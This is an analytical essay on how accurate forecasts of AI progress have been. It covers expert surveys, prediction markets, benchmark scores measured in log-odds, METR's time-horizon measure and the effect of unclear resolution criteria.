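| Median forecast in 2016 | Chance given for 5.5 years | Milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5.5 years | 50% or more | 8 | 4 |
| 6 to 10 years away | 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 20 to 50 years away | Less than 10% | 4 | 0 |

The share of predicted events that had happened fits the chances the researchers gave at all three distances, so the more distant forecasts were no worse than the near ones at that point. But six and a half years is too short to test a forecast of 35 or 50 years fully. It can only show whether the event happened very early.

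### The same questions six years later

Grace's team repeated the survey between June 12 and August 3, 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 738 researchers took part. The team kept all the old milestones, even those that AI might already have reached.

The essayist Scott Alexander compared the two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. By his count, AI had reached nine of the milestones in the 2022 survey, all before the researchers' median date.

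| Milestone | Year met | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026.5 |
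| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

The 2016 forecasts missed these dates by 2.2 years on average, and the 2022 forecasts missed them by 5.7 years, even though the second group of researchers had six more years of information.

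AI had already met the first three milestones when the 2022 survey began, and respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood a question about something AI could already do. Alexander raised this objection himself and answered it with the five milestones dated 2022, which he credits to ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the survey closed, so AI had not yet met these milestones when respondents answered, but the median forecasts for them were four to ten years away.

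The comparison in the table is still biased against the 2022 survey because it includes only milestones that AI had reached by 2023. The 2016 survey also made errors on milestones that AI had not reached by then. For example, its median date for AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans was around the start of 2022.

### Why every early result looks like an underestimate

The missing milestones are an example of censoring. Events that have not happened yet have no date to score, so the record leaves them out. Suppose a crowd gives each of 100 events a median of ten years, and each event has the same chance of happening every year until it does. If the crowd is well calibrated, about 19 of the events will happen within three years. An analyst who checks the record at that point will find 19 events that came earlier than the crowd's median and none that came later, because late events can't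 appear until after year ten. The crowd will seem to have underestimated progress every time, even though its forecasts were well calibrated.

In the 2016 survey, for example, fifteen milestones had a median forecast of exactly ten years. Assuming a constant hazard, about five of them should have arrived by February 2023. Six did, which is almost exactly what a calibrated crowd should expect, even though all six came earlier than the median forecast.

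Alexander judged in 2023 that nine milestones in the 2022 survey had come early and none had come late. Censoring also explains why none had come late. The survey's earliest median date was 2024, for beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, so no milestone could have been late by 2023.

Three of the nine early results had already happened when the researchers made their forecasts, which leaves 29 milestones to forecast. If each of these had a constant yearly chance of arriving that matched the researchers' median forecast, three or four should have arrived within a year. Six did, which is more than expected but not extraordinary.

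The researchers' 10% dates provide a stronger test because they don't require assuming a constant hazard. Alexander found that eight of the nine results came before the dates by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance. At least five of those eight must be among the six milestones met after the survey. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 29 milestones would ever have been met before their 10% dates. At least five were in the first year alone, which censoring can't explain.

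The researchers in 2022 therefore seem to have underestimated near-term progress. But ChatGPT accounts for five of the six results, so they are weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Alexander's list is also slightly inconsistent. He counts transcribing speech and recreating a video from a new angle as met in his table for the 2016 survey, but not in his table for 2022. If both count, 11 milestones came early.

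### A distance that sounds right

Alexander suggested that most researchers had never thought carefully about these milestones and gave a number of years that sounded right for the difficulty. If people say "six years" to mean "hard but not impossible", they will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event then happens in 2023, the first forecast will be off by one year and the second by five, even though both came from the same reasoning.

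The answers partly support this. In 2022, 16 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten years away. The median forecast was five years for folding laundry, for assembling any Lego set, and for winning at poker, which AI had already done in 2019. Separate estimates for 16 such different tasks seem unlikely to all give the same year.

Alexander also found that the predicted dates had moved later by a median of three years between the surveys, which were six years apart. That is halfway between keeping the original dates and always predicting the same number of years ahead. Grace and colleagues similarly found that the predicted dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016.

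A careful forecaster may also keep moving a date back. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening in any year until it happens, and in 2016 it was expected ten years away. If it hasn't happened by 2022, it is still expected ten years away, so the forecaster should move the date from 2026 to 2032. The later date is a problem only where AI had made progress that the forecaster should have noticed, as with poker.

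The theory that people always predict the same distance ahead also fails on the hardest tasks. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in 2051, and those in 2022 expected it in 2027. For proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, the median moved from 2066 to 2037. In October 2023, Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers and found that the dates for the same 32 tasks were on average one year earlier than in 2022. If researchers always predicted the same distance ahead, they would have given dates one year later. By then they had seen ChatGPT, and they seem to have changed their minds.

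### The most distant milestones arrive

The mathematics milestones allow a better test of long horizons because they were among the most distant on the list in 2016. According to the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, each solving a well-known open problem. Levermore's version of the theorem milestone also requires the AI to come up with the theorems, which solving known problems doesn't strictly demonstrate, but the proofs are clearly at the level the survey described.

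The result came about 40 years before the 2016 median and 11 years before the 2022 median, so the more distant forecast was much worse in years. But the researchers in 2016 had given a very wide range, from a 10% chance by 2026 to a 90% chance by 2106. The result fell around the early end of that range, which makes it a borderline case of a large miss.

The 2016 forecast for the Putnam math contest was less accurate. Researchers considered matching its top competitors easier than proving publishable theorems, yet they did not expect even a 10% chance of AI finding it feasible until 2031. A task counts as feasible if a lab could build a system to do it within a year. A lab whose AI can solve hundreds of open problems could almost certainly do that for the Putnam, so the 2016 forecast was a large miss, while the 2022 median of 2027 was close.

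### Forecasts of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how many prime numbers are below a given size. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs.

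Metaculus asked when someone would resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström reports that the central estimate was 2035 days before the announcement. It had been in the 2040s in July, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Mowshowitz warns that many users don't update their forecasts, so people who were paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

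The forecast of 2035 made a week before the proof is weaker evidence of a crowd error than it seems. If a crowd believes that a sudden event, such as a proof, is equally likely in any coming week, its median will stay years away until the event happens. The July forecast is a better test. Its median was in the 2040s, which under the same assumption implies about a 2% chance of a proof by the end of 2026, so the crowd missed by a lot.

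The crowd also had warnings that a full proof was becoming more likely to come soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved a weaker version with most of the same consequences for number theory. When someone at a dinner on November 19 asked him whether a full proof was still several years away, he advised against being sure. Metaculus users had moved their estimate by at least five years since July, but not far enough.

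Some prediction markets only look like failures. In April 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%, which was right to be low because Anthropic's AI found the proof. In February, traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 75% to "no proof". That market had only 16 traders, and it requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, so the November 2026 proof alone doesn't resolve it.

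### The Millennium Prize problems

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI released a solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026.

Crowds disagreed widely about when the next Millennium Prize Problem would be solved. In November 2025, isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, stood at 38%. On a related question, 61 forecasters put the next solution in September 2031, with a 25% chance before October 2028. On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters had earlier given a 58% chance. Horizon can't explain the gap between 25% and 58%, because the two Metaculus questions covered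 nearly the same event and a similar date.

Between August and September 2025, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a stricter question about the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the median forecasts of 277 experts, and its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a co-author of the panel study.

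The table compares both with a simple historical rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures have had a roughly constant chance of being solved each year, with half solved after about 100 years, though several biases may distort the figure. The first column of percentages applies that rate to the six problems that remained in 2025.

| By the end of | Historical rate | Experts | Mayland |
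|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 47% | 60% | 80% |

For 2027 and 2030, the experts' forecasts almost exactly match the rate at which people had solved such problems before AI could help. The match may be a coincidence, since the panel's question also required AI to contribute. But it suggests that the typical expert expected AI to make little difference to that rate before 2030.

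In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts argued that the problems needed deep new concepts, which current AI could not produce. The solution came only a few months later than Hassabis had predicted, though OpenAI released it rather than Google DeepMind.

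#### The two-year rule

The experts will nevertheless look right about 2027. The panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so no proof from 2026 can qualify by the end of 2027. Mayland noticed this rule and cut his 2027 forecast almost to zero. Some experts also mentioned it, but the median forecast stayed at 10%.

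The institute could accept a proof from 2026 by 2030, so the experts' 20% forecast for 2030 now looks far too low and Mayland's 40% somewhat low. The outcome is still uncertain, because the institute took more than seven years after publication to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture.

The rule splits the horizon into the time until AI finds a proof and the time until an institution accepts it. Crowds were badly wrong about the first. The second is easier to forecast from written rules, and it decides the outcome of the 2027 question. Two questions with the same deadline can therefore require very different amounts of progress.

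### Longer horizons need wider ranges

The longer a question's horizon, the wider a sensible forecast should be and the larger the error is likely to be in years or percentages. In the AI Progress tournament, for example, forecasts of paper counts in the big fields were further off over two years than over one.

Uncertainty can grow much faster for quantities that multiply. If a company's revenue might grow twofold to fivefold in a year, and that pace continues, it could grow 4-fold to 25-fold in two years. The top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom after one year and more than six times after two. A forecaster who keeps the one-year range for a two-year question will probably miss by a lot, but so will one whose one-year range was already too narrow. Respondents to the 2025 survey made large errors when forecasting AI companies' revenue only a year ahead.

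There is no good evidence that a forecast's horizon predicts whether a crowd will make its range wide enough. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave wider ranges for more distant milestones. For most milestones with a ten-year median, they gave a 10% chance within five years and a 90% chance within 15 or 20. Their narrowest range was for *Angry Birds*, with a 10% chance within two years and a 90% chance within six. When Alexander checked the survey in 2023, that was the only milestone whose result had fallen outside its range.

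## Where a benchmark score stood when the forecast was made

The record score on a benchmark is public when someone writes a question about it, so it could help predict which forecasts will be badly wrong. Crowds made their largest error on MATH, where the record was only 6.9%, and their forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified, where it was already above 70%. Both errors fit a simple account of how benchmark scores rise, but only a handful of forecasts support that account, and crowds have also made large errors on benchmarks whose scores were high and barely changing.

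### Why scores rise along an S-shaped curve

A benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. While AI systems are weak, each improvement lets them solve only a few more of the easiest tasks, so the score rises slowly. Later improvements let them solve the large group of medium-difficulty tasks, and the score rises quickly. Once only the hardest tasks remain, the score rises slowly again.

The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

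s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the score as a share of the maximum, t is the date, t₀ is the date when the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is a straight line in log-odds, because ln(s/(1 − s)) = k(t − t₀). Steady progress adds the same amount of log-odds each year, but the gain in percentage points depends on the starting score. The table shows the effect of a gain of 1 in log-odds at different points on the curve.

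| Score before | Score after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 |
| 40% | 64.4% | 24.4 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |

If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 5% in a year and keeps rising at the same pace in log-odds, it will reach about 12% after the second year and 26% after the third. A forecaster who expects another 3 points in the second year will predict 8%, which is much too low.

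Uncertainty about the pace also matters more at the bottom of the curve than at the top. Suppose a forecaster thinks next year's gain could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 in log-odds. A benchmark score of 6.9% would then rise to between 11% and 47%, while a score of 95% would rise to between 96.9% and 99.6%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same curve to compare AI systems. In its model, a system's score depends on the gap between the system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope that differs between benchmarks. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a modest gain in capability can raise the score from near 0 to near 100%. A gain of 1 in log-odds therefore represents different amounts of progress on different benchmarks.

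Real scores follow the curve only roughly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to the record scores on major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025. A logistic curve fitted best on MMLU and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A straight line fitted slightly better on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The best fit on HumanEval, a programming test, was a lopsided S-curve that levels off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

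That impossible ceiling illustrates a general problem with fitting S-curves. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, 2021) showed that fitted S-curves tend to predict the future poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. Early on, a curve that will level off at 60% looks much like one that will reach 100%. Benchmarks have a known maximum, which helps, but a forecaster with only two or three low scores still can't tell how steep the curve will be.

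Researchers still use the method. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench by fitting an S-curve to only the systems that had set records.

### The 2021 Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, opened the Hypermind contest in August 2021. It asked forecasters to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

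| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Adversarial images are pictures altered slightly to make a system misclassify them. The benchmark that used them was the only one of the four on which progress fell short of the forecast. This worried Steinhardt because he regarded that benchmark as a measure of safety. In log-odds, the crowd's forecast was 0.18 too high on adversarial images and 0.12 too low on the video test. Both results were somewhat in the tails of the crowd's forecasts, but the crowd had thought them possible.

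The other two results fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges, so both were large misses. On MATH, the forecasters had thought even a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, as Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023.

The forecasters had reasons to expect little progress. The researchers who released MATH in January 2021 found that scores rose very slowly as models grew. They wrote that if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as larger models. At least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was too far beyond what AI could do.

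The record then stayed at about 7% until Google published Minerva, a language model it had trained on a large amount of mathematical text, which scored 50.3%. Google published the result on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted for the question. If it had waited one more day, the question would have resolved at about 7%, below the crowd's forecast of 12.7%.

The median forecast was reasonable for a record that might not move at all, but the crowd was wrong to give almost no probability to a jump. Such jumps had happened before. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

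Hypermind's limit on the width of forecasts may have made the miss on MMLU look worse, but it can't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters who had no such limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026. Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022.

#### The later questions

The contest's forecasts for later years were even further off. In 2021, the crowd's median forecasts for MATH were 21% for June 2023 and 52% for June 2025. The 2023 result was 69.6%, 2.15 higher than the forecast in log-odds. By 2025, the best systems had scored over 97% on a subset of 500 MATH problems, above the crowd's range of about 40% to 60%.

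Hypermind collected new forecasts in the summer of 2022, after Minerva had raised the MATH record to 50%. The crowd did much better on MATH this time, and the 2023 result fell within its range. Since the crowd and the benchmark were the same, this is some evidence that the low starting score had caused the earlier error. But the crowd made another large error on MMLU, where the record was already 67.5%. In July 2022 its median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, and the result was 86.4%.

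Steinhardt said at the time that the MMLU forecast was too low. He estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would reach 74.2% without any further progress.

His own forecasts from that month did better. He had written down his reasons for them, and he checked those reasons a year later. For MATH, he had listed several likely sources of improvement and thought they could easily add 14 points in total. By his count, the actual gain was 18 points, and most of the improvements he had listed did happen, though he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Listing likely improvements was much harder when the record was 7% and nobody knew what would make it rise.

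In the first stage of the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the record score on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55% in 2024. They had not allowed for the Minerva model, which appeared around the time their forecasts were due. They raised their forecasts sharply in the later stage but still missed by a wide margin.

### Six forecasts in log-odds

The 2025 AI Digest survey adds four benchmarks with scores in percent. The table shows those forecasts, and the two for MATH and MMLU, in log-odds. The last column is the result minus the forecast, so a positive number means AI did better than the crowd expected.

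| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Gain the crowd expected | Actual gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.67 | 2.61 | +1.94 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 | +0.57 |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.53 | 0.97 | +0.44 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 | +0.03 |
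| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.06 | 0.51 | −0.55 |

The starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified are those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, while the survey was open.

The crowds expected gains of 0.5 to 1.5 on each of the six benchmarks, but the actual gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.6. They underestimated progress most on the benchmark with the lowest starting score and overestimated it on the one with the highest.

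Six cases are too few to show whether this is a real pattern. If starting scores were unrelated to the errors, the two rankings would still agree at least this well about one time in eight. Without MATH, the chance rises to about one in three. The cases also aren't independent, because the same people forecast four of the benchmarks over the same year, and the same few models set many of the records.

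The conversion also involves some arbitrary choices. Guessing earns about 25% on MMLU, so the effective range is 25% to 100%. Rescaling the scores to that range raises the difference from 0.44 to 0.56. OSWorld's designers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting score and result come from partly different tests.

The respondents' written reasons don't clearly support the S-curve explanation either. On Cybench, Epoch AI found that some respondents had ignored the existing trend and simply argued that the test was hard, which is the mistake the S-curve explanation predicts. But many others thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny, which is unrelated to the starting score. On OSWorld, models can do much of the test without looking at the screen, but cautious respondents thought the tasks required a good understanding of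 images, which they believed models lacked.

#### FrontierMath before and after o3

The record score on FrontierMath was 2% when the survey opened, and o3 raised it to about 24% during the survey. The crowd's forecast was almost exactly right, but because of this change it is not a clear counterexample to the link between low starting scores and large errors.

Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before o3 was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after o3 was around 10% above it. If those are percentage points, the early respondents expected a score of about 11% and missed by 1.7 in log-odds, almost as much as the crowd did on MATH. If they are proportions of the result, they expected about 28% and missed by 0.5. In either case, people who forecast when the record was 2% expected too little and people who forecast when it was 24% expected slightly too much,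 so the overall median was accurate because it combined the two groups.

The overall median of 40% is closer to the later group's median, so most respondents probably answered after o3. FrontierMath shows that crowds don't always underestimate progress from scores in the twenties, but its early forecasts fit the pattern for scores at the very bottom of the curve.

Like the later respondents, Epoch AI's reviewer expected too much after o3. In May 2025 the reviewer predicted that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of those would score around 75%. But how hard people found a problem did not reliably predict whether AI could solve it. The reviewer also concluded that they had given too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

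#### Large misses on scores that were hardly moving

The crowd can make large errors even when the starting score isn't low. In the AI Progress tournament, it was too confident that the records on three image tests, COCO, PASCAL-Context and ImageNet, would stand. Its forecasts were between 57% and 87%, and its errors in log-odds were all below 0.25, smaller than the error on OSWorld.

Crowds may underestimate how far a low score can rise, and they may be too sure that a score that has been flat for months will stay flat. The second error barely shows up in percentage points or log-odds, so detecting it requires comparing the result with the width of the forecast.

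### Overshooting near the top

Some respondents forecasting SWE-bench Verified explicitly used the S-curve, noting that the record was already 72% and arguing that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores are on the steep part of the curve. Others noted that AI companies were working hard to improve on this test. These arguments led to forecasts near 90%, where respondents expected scores to level off.

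The logistic curve is steepest around 50% and is already flattening at 72%. A gain of 1 in log-odds adds about 16 points from a start of 72%, compared with 24 from a start of 40%. To reach 88%, AI needed a log-odds gain of 1.06, about the same as the crowd expected on Cybench, but it achieved about half of that.

*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the same benchmark by the middle of 2025, but the best score in August was about 75%, according to a comment under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The difference is −0.64 in log-odds, close to the survey's −0.55.

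#### Faulty tasks and lower ceilings

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Even a perfect system will normally fail a task if the official answer is wrong or an automatic check rejects correct solutions. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, the score will level off at an effective maximum of 90%. To allow for this, the 1 at the top of the logistic formula becomes L, the effective maximum, and the log-odds become ln(s/(L − s)).

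Faulty tasks lower the highest score a model can reach on a benchmark, which can make a forecast much bolder than it looks. According to Epoch AI, separate analyses suggest that between 5% and 10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks are faulty. If the effective maximum is 90%, a forecast of 88% means that AI will solve about 98% of the solvable tasks. The difference between the result and the forecast, measured in log-odds, then widens from −0.55 to −1.60. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* estimated similar ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond.

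Faulty tasks don't explain why the record stopped at 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that they did, partly because the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. The reviewer suggested that models may simply have failed to solve some problems, or that the result was partly chance. In April 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model scored 93.9%, so either fewer than 10% of the tasks were faulty or models could pass some of the faulty ones. The survey's forecast of 88% was too high for December 2025, but the record passed it about three months later.

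Some forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum. On this benchmark, a score of 0 corresponds to the starting code that systems receive and 1 to the level of human experts. The survey's background information gave a maximum for each of the seven tasks, and these average 1.82. Epoch AI suspects that the respondents who predicted higher scores hadn't considered the limit. These individual mistakes did little harm to the crowd's accuracy, since the median forecast of 1.1 was close to the result of 1.13.

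#### Benchmarks that lose their value

Scores near a benchmark's maximum are also less useful for telling which system is better. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* measures this by how much scores vary among models released around the same time, a spread that shrinks as more models approach the maximum. Forecast errors near the maximum can also look trivial in percentage points. A forecast of 95% against a result of 97% is off by only 2 points but by 0.53 in log-odds, nearly as much as the forecast on OSWorld.

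When scores on a benchmark are already high, developers have less reason to run it. This can affect forecasts made several years ahead, because the questions are resolved using published scores. By 2025, researchers often reported scores on 500 MATH problems rather than the full set, so a question about the full set had no obvious answer. By June 2023, there were already several techniques that should have improved GPT-4's MMLU score, but nobody had published an MMLU result using them.

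The RE-Bench result has the same weakness. It came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which evaluators had tested on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, so the crowd's near-perfect forecast might have been too low.

### METR's time horizon

One response to saturation is to use a measure without a maximum, such as METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs, whatever time the AI takes.

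METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates an AI system's 50% time horizon. METR first estimates how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes people, mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt them. It then runs the system on the tasks and fits a logistic curve relating the system's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success.

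For METR's time horizon, the S-curve describes one system's results on tasks of different lengths. The horizon has grown exponentially over time, and METR sees no sign of it leveling off, so forecasters can think in doubling times and avoid the distortions at the top and bottom of a percentage scale.

The horizon still wasn't easy to forecast. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by December, a doubling about every seven months. At the pace of recent years, a doubling every four months, it would have reached about 6.4 hours. METR published the Mythos preview's result of just over 3 hours before the survey closed, and that result already covered most of the gain the experts expected.

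The panel's longer-range forecast may also have been too cautious. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

#### A forecast revised after seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, revised her forecast in the opposite way to a crowd that waits for news. On January 14, 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up.

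Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. On March 5, Cotra raised her end-of-year forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She noted that METR's set contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

Cotra also argued that the horizon might start to grow faster than exponentially. A one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller pieces. A system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much longer projects by dividing them up. She doubted that this would fully work, because even dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. METR also tries to exclude tasks that people could trivially split, and it would count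 a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

#### Running out of hard tasks

Although the time horizon has no maximum, METR can measure a system's limit only if its task set includes some tasks that the system fails. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated.

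The estimates became much less certain as a result. Understanding AI quoted David Rein of METR as warning that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top was more than 12 times the bottom. The top of Cotra's January range was less than three times the bottom, so she had allowed less uncertainty for a year of progress than there was in measuring one existing model.

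Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. When it added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026).

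*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis of results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, found that among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a constant doubling time across the whole scale assumes that each doubling is equally hard, which may be as misleading as assuming that each percentage point is equally hard to gain.

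*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the horizon estimates depend on the human task times. Changing the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A true horizon of 3.4 hours could then be estimated at anywhere from about 1.5 to 8 hours, so the answer to a question about the number of hours depends heavily on how METR measures the time people take.

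#### The position in December 2026

On November 20, METR published new results with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

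If that refers to the 50% horizon and a week means 40 hours, the result falls around the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Her revised forecast of more than 100 hours looks too high. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would take almost five more months to go from 40 hours to 100.

The panel's medians for the 80% horizon look too low. This horizon is usually several times shorter than the 50% one. GPT-5's 80% horizon, for example, was 25 minutes, and its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The same ratio would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at about 7 hours, twice what the experts expected for December and close to the eight hours they expected around 2030. Another estimate, which Naam (2026) discusses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, but it was extrapolated from general benchmark results rather than measured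 by running METR's tasks.

Naam mainly argues that such figures greatly exceed what AI can do in ordinary work. He calculates that 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for research tasks inside the company. METR's tasks are well defined and have clear criteria for success, while real work is messier. The new set is somewhat closer to real work. It includes more open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

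Forecasters in early 2026 predicted results on the old set of tasks, which could no longer measure the best systems by the end of the year. The accuracy of their forecasts now depends partly on how closely the new tasks match the old ones.

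## Unclear rules for deciding the outcome

A crowd can predict AI progress correctly and still score badly if the person who resolves the question interprets its criteria differently than the crowd did. Unclear criteria raise Brier scores, and in several cases they determined whether the crowd seemed to expect progress too soon or too late. But most of the largest errors on AI questions came from questions whose outcome nobody seriously disputed.

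### What a wrong ruling costs

Suppose an event has probability p. If it happens, whoever resolves the question rules "yes" with probability s. If it doesn't happen, they still rule "yes" with probability f. The chance of a "yes" ruling is then:

P(yes) = p·s + (1 − p)·f

With perfectly clear rules, s is 1 and f is 0, so the chance of a "yes" ruling is p. If an event is 80% likely, and the criteria lead to a "yes" ruling for 70% of events that happen and 5% of those that don't, the chance of a "yes" ruling is 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.57.

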